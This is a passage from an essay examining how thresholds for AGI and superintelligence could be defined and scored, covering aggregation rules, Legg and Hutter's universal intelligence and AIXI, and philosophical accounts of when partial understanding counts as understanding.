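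For a capability threshold, it makes more sense to test the model with its tools. A three-week project will show whether a notebook can substitute for memory, so there is no need to ban notebooks beforehand. If the notebook works, the system has the capability that the threshold is about. Testing the model alone remains useful to engineers who want to know why a system fails. The boundary between model and tool is also blurry. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a future memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, and another engineer might call that module a tool.

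Comparing an AI system with people is fair only if both get the same help. A system with a search engine may beat people who answer from memory but lose to people who can also search.

Supervision matters as much as tools. If a person chooses the problem, notices the mistakes and decides when the work is finished, that person produced part of the result. OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" excludes systems that need much supervision. Morris and colleagues instead grade autonomy on a separate scale, from an AI that someone uses as a tool to one that acts as an independent agent. A very capable system could then have little autonomy because its owners choose to limit it. Keeping the scales separate is clearer, provided that testers record how much help people gave. Otherwise a weak system could pass the threshold because an expert corrected every second answer.

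The test also has to consider speed, since a self-driving car that takes ten seconds to identify a pedestrian is unsafe even if it is correct. *A Definition of AGI* gives up to 10 points for speed. Burnell and colleagues don't include speed among their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring it for every faculty.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a system gets full marks in nine equally weighted domains and zero in long-term memory. It may reason superbly, but every morning it has forgotten the colleagues, decisions and mistakes of the day before. Its average is

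(9 × 100 + 0)/10 = 90 percent.

If the rule is to take the lowest score, the system gets 0 percent. It also gets 0 percent under the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, because one score is zero. *A Definition of AGI* uses nearly the same example to warn about its own average. It describes such a system as impaired by a kind of amnesia and recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

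The choice of rule affects how much a partial repair raises the overall score. The harmonic mean in this table is the number of domains divided by the sum of 1/s across them, where s is a domain's score. It gives low scores even more weight than the geometric mean does.

| Rule | Memory at 0% | Memory at 10% | Memory at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 79% | 93% |
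| Harmonic mean | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | 50% |

The most useful improvement anyone could make to this system would barely raise the average. The geometric mean rises too much, from 0 to 79 percent, when the system goes from remembering nothing to remembering a tenth of what it should.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average because it assumes that a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Engines and organisations don't work like that if one failed part stops the rest. Fourati puts all four rules into one formula, the generalised mean:

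Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati finds the lowest score too crude to track progress, because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. He instead proposes averaging Mₚ over every value of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 percent to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 percent to 24 percent. Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the published table.

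These low figures depend partly on the formula's treatment of zeros. Fourati replaces any score of zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0, but the substitution raises it to 16 percent. Replacing the zero with 1 percent of full marks would raise it to about 39 percent. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, so the geometric mean could be almost anything between 16 and 39 percent. The proposed measure uses the same substitution and also depends on the chosen range of p.

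Fourati argues that 24 percent fits better with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support because the 24 percent figure and the puzzle scores measure different things on unrelated scales, so their closeness could easily be a coincidence.

The complaint about averages is sound, even if the replacement is fragile. Averages work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who does well in one domain usually does at least passably in the others. Hardly anyone has nine perfect scores and a zero, so a total of 90 is informative. AI systems are often far above human level in some tasks and below it in others, so the same total can describe a system that is capable in every domain or one that cannot retain what it learns.

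A rule with a minimum in every domain avoids this problem, but it is harder to meet than it sounds. For example, a rule could require a system to beat the human median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. Half of people beat the median in any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat it in all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fail. A system that passed would therefore be more consistently able than the typical human, even though each cut-off is only the median.

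Functional adequacy is also a minimum, since a tiny error on one task doesn't make up for a large error on another. The best rule may therefore be a set of separate minimums, chosen for the work the system has to do. A translator of single documents may not need long-term memory, but a manager of a year-long project does. A single general verdict requires either an average, which can hide a disabling gap, or a minimum that most humans would fail.

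### Which humans

Some critics object that "human level" doesn't specify a level. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, points out that people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on a standard list of tasks or a way to combine the scores. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition.

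Choosing a population and a percentile answers much of this. A car manufacturer can design a seat for 95 percent of adults in a country without believing there is one human height. "The 50th percentile of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education" is similarly precise, as long as the testers report how uncertain their estimates are. Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: poor tasks, tests that don't isolate the faculty they are supposed to measure, and systems that give different answers to the same question.

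A percentile threshold still requires someone to choose the comparison population. The Welsh translator and the average school-leaver are both human, and the choice between them affects the required level far more than any refinement of the statistics. A percentile on a test also doesn't cover work that only a few people can do. A system's rank among all adults is little help in judging whether it can replace a research mathematician.

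Majumdar also argues that humans aren't general. They fail at long sums that any calculator can do, and they are good at conversation because they grew up surrounded by it. He is right that human ability isn't universal, which is a difficulty for definitions of AGI as the ability to solve every problem. But most of the definitions here require only human-level breadth, so limits on human breadth lower the threshold without making it meaningless.

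### Which tasks

A system may pass a test made up mostly of essays and fail one made up mostly of videos. Majumdar turns this observation into a formal argument that nobody can call a system an AGI without naming the tasks. He describes AGI by nine conditions, including the ability to adapt, to transfer what it has learned and to judge its own chances of success. The simplest is breadth. Let μ be the mix of tasks, which gives the probability of drawing each task τ. Let Π(τ) be the system's performance on τ, θ the pass mark, and δ the share of failures that the definition tolerates. The system is broad enough if

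P(Π(τ) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, with τ drawn from μ.

Majumdar proves that the verdict can change when μ changes. If a system can do one task but not another, it passes a test consisting only of the first and fails a test consisting only of the second. Giving ten domains equal weight is also a choice of mix. A grader who gave mathematics 50 points and speed none would get a different total for GPT-5, and neither would be the only correct total.

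Several of his stronger conclusions don't follow. He claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix can cost a system its AGI status. His own proof requires replacing a share of the tasks larger than δ, and a little algebra gives the exact amount. Suppose the system fails a share f of the original tasks, and someone replaces a share η of the mix with tasks that it fails. The new failure rate is f + η(1 − f), so the system still passes as long as

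η ≤ (δ − f)/(1 − f).

If the definition allows 10 percent failures and the system fails 2 percent, an opponent has to replace more than 8 percent of the task mix with tasks the system fails. Only a system already at the limit can lose its status through an arbitrarily small change. Anyone setting a threshold should therefore look at how far a system is from the limit, as well as whether it passes.

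Majumdar also concludes that no fixed standard of expected performance can hold for every mix of tasks. But he proves that a system's worst result over all mixes equals its score on its worst single task. A system that passes every task on the list will therefore pass any mix of them, so the standard "pass everything" doesn't depend on the mix. That standard may be too strict for any real system, but it is coherent. His theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap. His definition of robustness tolerates some failures, but in the theorem he counts a system as not robust if a disturbance harms its performance on any share of tasks above zero, so the proof works only when the tolerated share is zero.

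Majumdar's last major result uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's work on the halting problem, to argue that no program can correctly certify AGI in every case. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, and his agents have fixed budgets of time and computing power. With a finite list of tasks, an examiner could run an agent on each one until it finished or used up its budget, then count the passes. This could take far too long to be practical, but it is possible in principle, whereas no program can decide for every program whether it halts.

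A threshold for AGI still has to name the tasks, the pass mark and the resources. Majumdar calls AGI timelines category errors when they lack these details, which seems too harsh on people who are speaking loosely. A forecast that gives the details is an ordinary prediction that may turn out right or wrong.

### Where to draw the line

Even after the comparison group and the tasks are chosen, the cut-off looks arbitrary. No finding in psychology favors the 50th percentile over the 49th, and a system that gains the one point it needs to reach the cut-off may be no more useful than before.

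The term "AGI" can be useful without a sharp boundary while the goal is distant, then stop being useful once systems are good enough for people to disagree about whether they qualify. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. People may disagree about which outlying towns belong to the Bay Area, but they agree that Oakland does and Chicago doesn't. The name is precise enough for someone in New York who is deciding which way to drive, but she will need an address when she gets close.

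This reply works if people disagree only about borderline cases, but some of the disagreement about AGI is more fundamental. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and compared it with several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency, and the economic definitions required evidence about replacing workers that nobody had supplied. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement. But it suggests that people can agree about what a system does and disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they value different achievements.

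Another response is to drop the single threshold. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), treat generality as a matter of degree. It is one of four dimensions in their profiles of AI agents, along with autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity. A regulator could then worry about a narrow system with great autonomy and efficacy without first deciding whether it counted as AGI. She would still have to choose the point at which a rule applies, but she could choose it for the risk in question, so rules about hacking and medical advice could use different points. For the same reason, Burnell and colleagues advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the work it will do as well as on general abilities.

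A vague threshold causes the most trouble when money depends on it, as OpenAI and its investor Microsoft found. Their agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board decided that AGI had been reached, so the board would have been judging a question in which its own company had a large stake. *A Definition of AGI* cites a report that the two companies had treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check a profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that it is a poor sign of general intelligence, since a narrow technology like the iPhone can also earn billions.

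In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This dealt with the conflict of interest but left the experts to decide what AGI meant. In 2026 the companies replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 however far OpenAI's technology advances, and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032. These dates are as arbitrary as any percentile threshold, but both companies can tell when a date has passed.

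## How a threshold for superintelligence is set

An AGI has to match people, while a superintelligence has to exceed them. Its threshold therefore needs a margin, as well as the tasks, comparison group and conditions that an AGI threshold needs. Let h(t) be human performance on a task t, and m(t) the required lead. The system's own performance, s(t), must satisfy

s(t) ≥ h(t) + m(t)

on all or nearly all of the tasks. Anyone who uses this formula still has to choose the humans and the size of the lead.

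### Better than whom, and by how much

I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". His definition is broader than it has to be for this argument, which would also hold for a machine superior only at engineering.

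In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term slightly more loosely, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, defines superintelligence as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

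All three definitions compare a machine's performance with people's, and none requires the machine to know everything. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which humans to compare the machine with, while Good's and the AI Futures Project's specify the best. The choice matters because a system could easily outperform a typical radiologist at reading X-rays and still do worse than the best one.

Words like "far", "greatly" and "much" leave the margin vague. One option is to require a machine to lead the best person by as much as the best person leads a typical professional. If a typical chess professional has a rating of 2,500 and the world's best player has 2,850, the gap is 350 points and the threshold would be 3,200. This rule adapts to each task, but it can fail when the scale has a maximum. If a typical accountant scores 90 out of 100 on an exam and the best accountant scores 99, the machine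 would need 108.

### Competing with an entire research field

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a much higher bar. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They chose groups partly because one AI might run as millions of copies in parallel, which makes it hard to say what counts as an individual. The comparison is with the best that people from anywhere in the world could achieve, whether as a well-coordinated team or through one outstanding person.

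Genewein and colleagues illustrate the threshold by imagining tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for 10 years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. That is about the size of a research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. For 20,000 experts, that would mean outdoing 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

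Other writers use the same words for different levels. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes AGI as the kind of intelligence that large groups of top experts would have if combined, and uses "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. A system that exactly equalled such a group would be an AGI by this definition, but far above Google DeepMind's AGI threshold. Genewein and colleagues also recognise a level between their two thresholds. A system that only matched human experts, but in a broad range of fields, would arguably be superintelligent in a sense, since no person is an expert in so many things.

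The threshold limits people to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, people could in principle match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that 10 years and the technology of 2010 would not be enough to build one. A fixed date also keeps a system from losing the label when it goes on sale. Otherwise, anyone with access could use the system to perform as well as it does.

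The disadvantage of a fixed date is that the standard gets easier relative to what living people can do. A system built in 2040 might beat the experts of 2010 but lose to a team using the ordinary software of 2040. It would be a superintelligence by 2010 standards, just as a price can be given in 2010 pounds, and leaving out the date would mislead people.

Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it could set the threshold much higher, since people equipped with AI might still add something useful long after the AI could beat any unaided team. They also thought it encouraged the mistaken belief that people would then be obsolete. Even if people could no longer improve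 an ASI's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards things they find worthwhile.

The mistake comes more from the name than from the test, but the worry about how high the threshold is set is reasonable. Whether people can still contribute is a separate question from whether a machine has overtaken them. The rejected definition does work for some simple tasks. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses meets it at that game, because human help could not improve its play.

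The preferred definition is hard to test because the comparison would require hiring 20,000 experts for a decade and denying them everything invented since 2010. Genewein and colleagues accept that this would be a completely impractical benchmark, and they say that how to measure general superhuman intelligence with a finite, practical test is an unsolved problem. People might not even recognise an ASI if they gave it only mundane tasks.

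They also quote a smaller test from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. Testers would have to keep a century of later physics out of the AI's training data. Passing would show rare originality, but only on one problem that one person had already solved, so it would be little evidence of the system's breadth or its lead over large groups.

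### Limits and low ceilings

Genewein and colleagues state that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Logical and physical limits would still apply to it. It could not send a signal faster than light or compute without energy. It would need time and materials to build things and to experiment on organisms or economies too complicated to simulate. A system far beyond human level might not be able to cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

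These limits rarely determine whether a particular achievement is possible. Provably perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer could handle, but chess programs beat every human without it. A proof that the perfect solution is unattainable gives little indication of how good a practical approximation could be. Genewein and colleagues argue that for many problems, the only way to find out may be to build the approximation and run it.

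This uncertainty makes it harder to handle tasks where nothing can far exceed human performance, such as noughts and crosses, which is limited by its rules, and long-range weather forecasting, which is limited by chaos. Most definitions allow for such cases by requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to the same phrase in a definition of AGI, calling it useless until someone specifies what "virtually" means. The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" the speed of light. Reaching 99 percent of that speed takes about 50 percent more energy than reaching 98 percent, so the forecast depends heavily on which figure "almost" means.

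A fixed quota of exceptions would be a poor solution. If the definition excused 5 percent of tasks, a system could use the whole allowance on scientific research and still pass. It would be better to excuse a task for a reason. Let c(t) be the best performance that anyone or anything could achieve on the task, and ε(t) a small tolerance. The system would need

s(t) ≥ min(h(t) + m(t), c(t) − ε(t)).

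To count as superintelligent, a system must either beat people by the full margin or come very close to the best possible performance. Suppose the best human forecasters can predict the weather nine days ahead, the physical limit is 10 days and the required lead is five. The system would have to predict it almost 10 days ahead, whereas a rule that always required the full lead would set an impossible threshold of 14. On an accountant's exam, the system would need a score close to the maximum of 100.

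This works only when someone knows the best possible performance. Mathematicians can work out perfect play in noughts and crosses, but nobody knows the most persuasive speech a lawyer could make to a jury. A machine only slightly more persuasive than the best lawyers might be close to the limit or might just be mediocre, so the examiner would have to record that task as undecided.

Some tasks limit speed too. An ASI might satisfy Google DeepMind's definition at an easy task by giving the same perfect answer ten times faster. But if a medical trial has to follow patients for 10 years, an ASI can't finish it in one year unless it finds another way to get the same evidence. The tenfold speed requirement therefore needs an exception for tasks that depend on slow physical processes.

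### A scale without people

All these thresholds measure a machine against humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute scale. An IQ score gives a person's position within a group, which works poorly for machines because some may be vastly more capable than others and new technology keeps changing the group. They drew on many experts' definitions to describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

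Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. For example, the agent might guess how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then see the coins and receive a reward if it was right.
- V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The rewards are scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
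- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ_μ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. An agent that bets on 10 does better on average under this weighting.

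A toy version with three environments shows how the score favours breadth:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Complex | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A generalist can score higher than a specialist without being perfect in any environment. For this reason, Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low. A simple program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats them would score higher, because it could make some progress in many more environments.

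The formula has no term for knowledge, so knowledge affects the score only by helping the agent earn rewards. Legg and Hutter use a game to illustrate the difference between intelligence and knowing the facts. A questioner points at $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?". The player gets the note for answering yes and nothing for answering no. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player will say yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. An omniscient player would say no, and so might a very dim one who had not noticed the pattern. The intelligent player dies despite making the best choice given the evidence.

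Genewein and colleagues use this scale to explain what they mean by AGI and ASI, but they don't assign either a number, which would be difficult to do. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, and thought the result might be unimpressive because the brain is specialised for information from human senses. The complexity K also cannot be computed in general. A tester could generate random programs, run the agent in the environments they describe and weight the results by program length, but this would give only an estimate. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

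### The agent at the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier. AIXI starts by assuming that it may be in any environment a computer could simulate, and gives simpler environments a higher probability. It updates those probabilities after each observation. It then considers the futures that could follow from each action and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

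AIXI needs the exact complexity of every environment, so no computer can run it. Real systems can only approach its score from below, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such systems could in principle get as close as anyone likes. In their version of the score, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by copying its choices for the first k steps from a stored table and doing anything afterwards. But even if the environment had only two possible responses at each step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10^30 entries, and nobody has a practical way to work them out. The proof shows that nearly perfect agents exist mathematically, but not how to build one.

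Even AIXI is not omniscient. It starts with a preference for simplicity but no particular facts about the world, and it scores highest on average, not in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because a purpose-built driving system starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth. The comparison is a little unfair because AIXI is a method of learning. Genewein and colleagues say that a trained AI model should compete with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised system might still win on a narrow set of tasks, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set became broader.

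AIXI may also remain ignorant of some things forever. It learns to predict the results of its own actions, but generally not of actions it never takes. Leike and Hutter constructed an extreme case in which AIXI starts out strongly believing that departing from a routine will permanently end all rewards. As long as the routine yields enough reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that the belief is false. When predicting a string of zeros and ones, for example, AIXI will keep following such a routine even if it is right only a third of the time, although random guesses would be right half the time.

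### What the weights depend on

AIXI can have such strange beliefs because its starting probabilities depend on the reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine changes each probability by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large. If translating between two machines takes 10 extra bits, a probability could change by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

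Even a single bit can change the result of the toy example. Suppose that on another machine the medium and complex environments each need one more bit. Their weights fall to 1/8 and 1/16, and the generalist's score falls to

0.5 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.40.

The specialist still scores 0.50, so it is now the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter proved that this kind of reversal has no limit. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score almost zero on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone can identify a natural reference machine.

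The machines in their proofs are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but there is no agreed test for which machines are natural. We could require a short translation to some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Majumdar's point that a verdict on AGI depends on the mix of tasks therefore applies here too.

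Some critics reject weighting environments by simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A learner may be wise to try simple explanations first, but it doesn't follow that success in simple worlds matters most, since doctors and engineers need a system that does well in one complicated world.

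Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a similar criticism and suggest that the score could cover only tasks of current and future human interest. Strictly excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. Someone would also have to decide which tasks interest humans, so the absolute scale would again depend on people.

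## When partial understanding counts as understanding

Thresholds for AGI and superintelligence measure results, so a system might meet one without understanding anything. Deciding whether an incomplete picture of the world counts as understanding requires a different threshold for how much of a subject a person has to grasp. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have debated where to set it, mostly with students and scientists in mind.

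### Knowing enough for the task

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, measures a person's understanding of something by how close it comes to maximal understanding, which requires knowing everything there is to know about it and having that knowledge as well connected as it could be. The statement "she understands it" is true if she comes close enough to succeed at whatever task the context calls for.

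The connections matter because someone can know several facts without seeing how they support each other. Kelp imagines a man who learns several facts about a piece of litmus paper, including that acid turns it red and that a certain sample was acid. He hears each fact from a different person in a different language and hasn't yet put them together. He knows all the facts but understands little or nothing about why the paper changed colour, and learning more facts in the same way would not help.

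In symbols, let d(S, P) be the distance between person S's knowledge of a phenomenon P and the maximum, and let r(c) be the largest distance that a context c allows. Then "S understands P" is true in that context if

d(S, P) ≤ r(c).

This has the same form as functional adequacy, e(t) ≤ ε(t), with distance from full knowledge in place of error on a task.

A child who has learned that the sea comes in and goes out about twice a day, and that the Moon causes this, knows something about the tides.

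A sailor wants to cross a sandbar in a boat that needs two and a half metres of water. The water over the bar is one metre deep at low tide and will rise by six metres in about six hours. She uses the rule of twelfths, by which the water rises by one, two, three, three, two and one twelfths of the total in successive hours. She needs another metre and a half, which is a quarter of the rise, so she waits two hours.

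An oceanographer knows why there are two tides a day. The Moon pulls hardest on the near side of the Earth and least on the far side, which stretches the ocean both towards the Moon and away from it. She also knows why the Sun raises smaller tides than the Moon. The stretching is proportional to mass and falls with the cube of distance. The Sun is about 27 million times as massive as the Moon and 390 times as far away, so its effect is 27,000,000/390³, or about 0.46 times the Moon's.

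How much someone must know to count as understanding a subject depends on what the understanding is needed for. A teacher marking a quiz can truthfully say that a child understands the tides. A skipper choosing someone to bring the boat in would say this of a sailor but not of the child, and engineers planning a barrage across an estuary would want an oceanographer. Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, makes the same point with the example of an eight-year-old who has studied human evolution. Her teachers may say that she understands it, but a committee hiring a professor of biology would not.

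Kelp's threshold differs slightly from a capability threshold because it depends on whether the person would succeed if she also had the necessary skills. He includes this condition partly for dyslexic students, who may understand a subject even if they can't do any of the tasks that would show it. He also accepts that a being that knew everything but could not draw an inference, make a prediction or do anything else would still understand everything, even though it would fail every test of capability. Conversely, a program that solves a puzzle by trying every arrangement gets the answer with little or no understanding.

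A bigger gap in the account is that nobody knows how to calculate d. Kelp gives only a rule for easy comparisons. One person understands a phenomenon better than another if she has all the other's beliefs about it, knows everything the other knows and more, and connects what she knows at least as well. The rule ranks the oceanographer above the child only if the child has no mistaken beliefs that the oceanographer lacks. It can't rank the oceanographer and the sailor, because each knows things that the other doesn't.

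### Building up from a minimum

Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, starts from minimal understanding and works up, focusing on understanding why something happens. According to Hubert and Malfatti's *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023), he holds that a person minimally understands this if she believes an explanation that is at least approximately correct. She understands better as she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they are related. For example, oxygen helps to explain any fire, but it is rarely the best explanation, because it is also present where nothing burns. Someone who sees this understands the fire better than someone who only knows that oxygen was there. Understanding is ideal when it is logically impossible to understand better.

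Khalifa also thinks that how close to the ideal a person has to come depends on the context. He says his understanding of why his car moves is good enough for driving around Vermont, because he knows how to press the accelerator, but not good enough for a repair shop. Unlike Kelp, he sets a minimum that applies in every context. Suppose the sailor had no idea what causes the tides and relied on printed tables and the rule of twelfths. Kelp could say that she understands the tides well enough to cross the bar, but Khalifa would deny that she understands why they happen, even if she always crossed safely.

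Whether this minimum is too high depends partly on a thought experiment of Galileo's. Suppose heavy objects fell faster than light ones. A light stone tied to a heavy one should then slow it down, but the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction shows that the rate of fall can't depend on weight, but it doesn't explain what the rate does depend on. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a person who follows this reasoning has gained understanding without an explanation, and Kelp agrees. He thinks that philosophers who start by looking for a minimum tend to set it too high, and that it is better to describe the ideal first and measure from there.

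### Understanding as an ability

Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, which Kelp sets out and criticises, is closer to a capability threshold. Wilkenfeld holds that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one could adjust in small ways to draw useful conclusions about it or act on it. The context determines how useful the conclusions have to be. A sailor who hears that a strong wind is holding the water back can adjust her picture of the tide and wait another half hour, while the child can only repeat what she has learned.

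Kelp objects that a person can manipulate a fantasy just as easily. Someone might invent a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She could revise the story and draw conclusions from it without understanding anything about elephants. Wilkenfeld can partly answer this, since conclusions from a false story would soon turn out to be useless. But Kelp adds that the story would not give her understanding even if it happened to be true, and that case is harder to exclude. Kelp also objects that an all-knowing being would understand even if it couldn't do anything. This is less persuasive, because anyone who thinks understanding is partly an ability will deny that such a being understands.

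Wilkenfeld later proposed judging understanding by both its accuracy and how easily the person can use it. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, adds two more conditions. In his account, a person understands a subject through a theory only if she is sufficiently committed to the theory, meaning that she is willing to rely on it. How well she understands the subject then depends on three things:

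- grasp, or how well she can use the theory;
- fit, or how well the theory matches the facts;
- justification, or how good her reasons are for relying on it.

In an earlier version, Baumberger and Brun also counted stronger commitment towards better understanding. Baumberger now treats commitment only as a requirement, so relying more heavily on a theory doesn't improve understanding.

The qualities can conflict. A more detailed climate model may fit the facts better but be so complicated that scientists struggle to use it. Baumberger thinks the better fit is worth the added complexity for someone who needs reliable projections for one region, whereas a teacher may do better with a crude model that students can follow. He doubts that anyone could find a formula for these trade-offs. He also allows that understanding can belong to a research group, or to a scientist together with a computer.

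A weighted sum, like one in Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, shows how much depends on the trade-off. Suppose the sailor scores 0.9 for grasp and 0.4 for fit, while the oceanographer, who can't get much out of her model without a computer, scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on grasp, their totals are

sailor: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w)

oceanographer: 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w).

The sailor ranks higher whenever w is more than 5/9. The numbers are invented, but the ranking of any two people with different strengths will flip at some weight, so "who understands the tides better?" may have no answer until someone chooses the weights.

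### What ideal understanding would take

Hubert and Malfatti think Kelp's ideal is right as a general framework but too remote from scientific practice. They list five conditions for a scientist to understand something ideally through a theory. The theory must be accurate enough, and it must be intelligible to her. She must be able to draw enough truths from it, have good grounds for endorsing it, and find that it fits with the rest of what she believes.

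Their example for good grounds is a doctor who correctly diagnoses a common cold in January 2020. She has examined the patient carefully, but a Wi-Fi fault has kept her from seeing an official warning that COVID-19 can cause the same symptoms. Her diagnosis is reasonable given what she has considered, but not given everything available to her. An ideal understander would be justified in both respects.

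The condition about fitting with other beliefs comes from the history of physics. When Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, most of his contemporaries believed bodies could affect each other only by contact. Some of them could calculate expertly with the law but could not make sense of a pull across empty space. Hubert and Malfatti think these readers would have understood more if they had resolved the conflict between the law and their belief about contact.

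Hubert and Malfatti argue that understanding can also improve without any gain in prediction. They imagine a successful theory of physics with 23 fundamental constants. A thousand years later, scientists replace it with a theory that has only three constants and makes exactly the same predictions. They argue that it would be odd to deny that the simpler theory gives a better understanding.

Baumberger questions whether there is one ideal of understanding for every context. Kelp could reply that a scale can have an end that nobody reaches, just as engineers measure temperature from absolute zero. But engineers also agree on the size of a degree, and philosophers have no comparable unit for understanding.

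### Whether the theory has to be true

None of these philosophers thinks a person has to know everything about a subject to understand it. The harder question is whether she can understand it through a false theory.

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject requires mostly true beliefs about it. According to Kelp, Kvanvig tolerates false beliefs at the edges of a subject but not at its centre. A historian could get the date of a battle wrong and still understand the war, but not if she thought the losing side had won.

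Catherine Elgin argues that even the central ideas can be false. Her best-known example is the ideal gas law,

pV = nRT,

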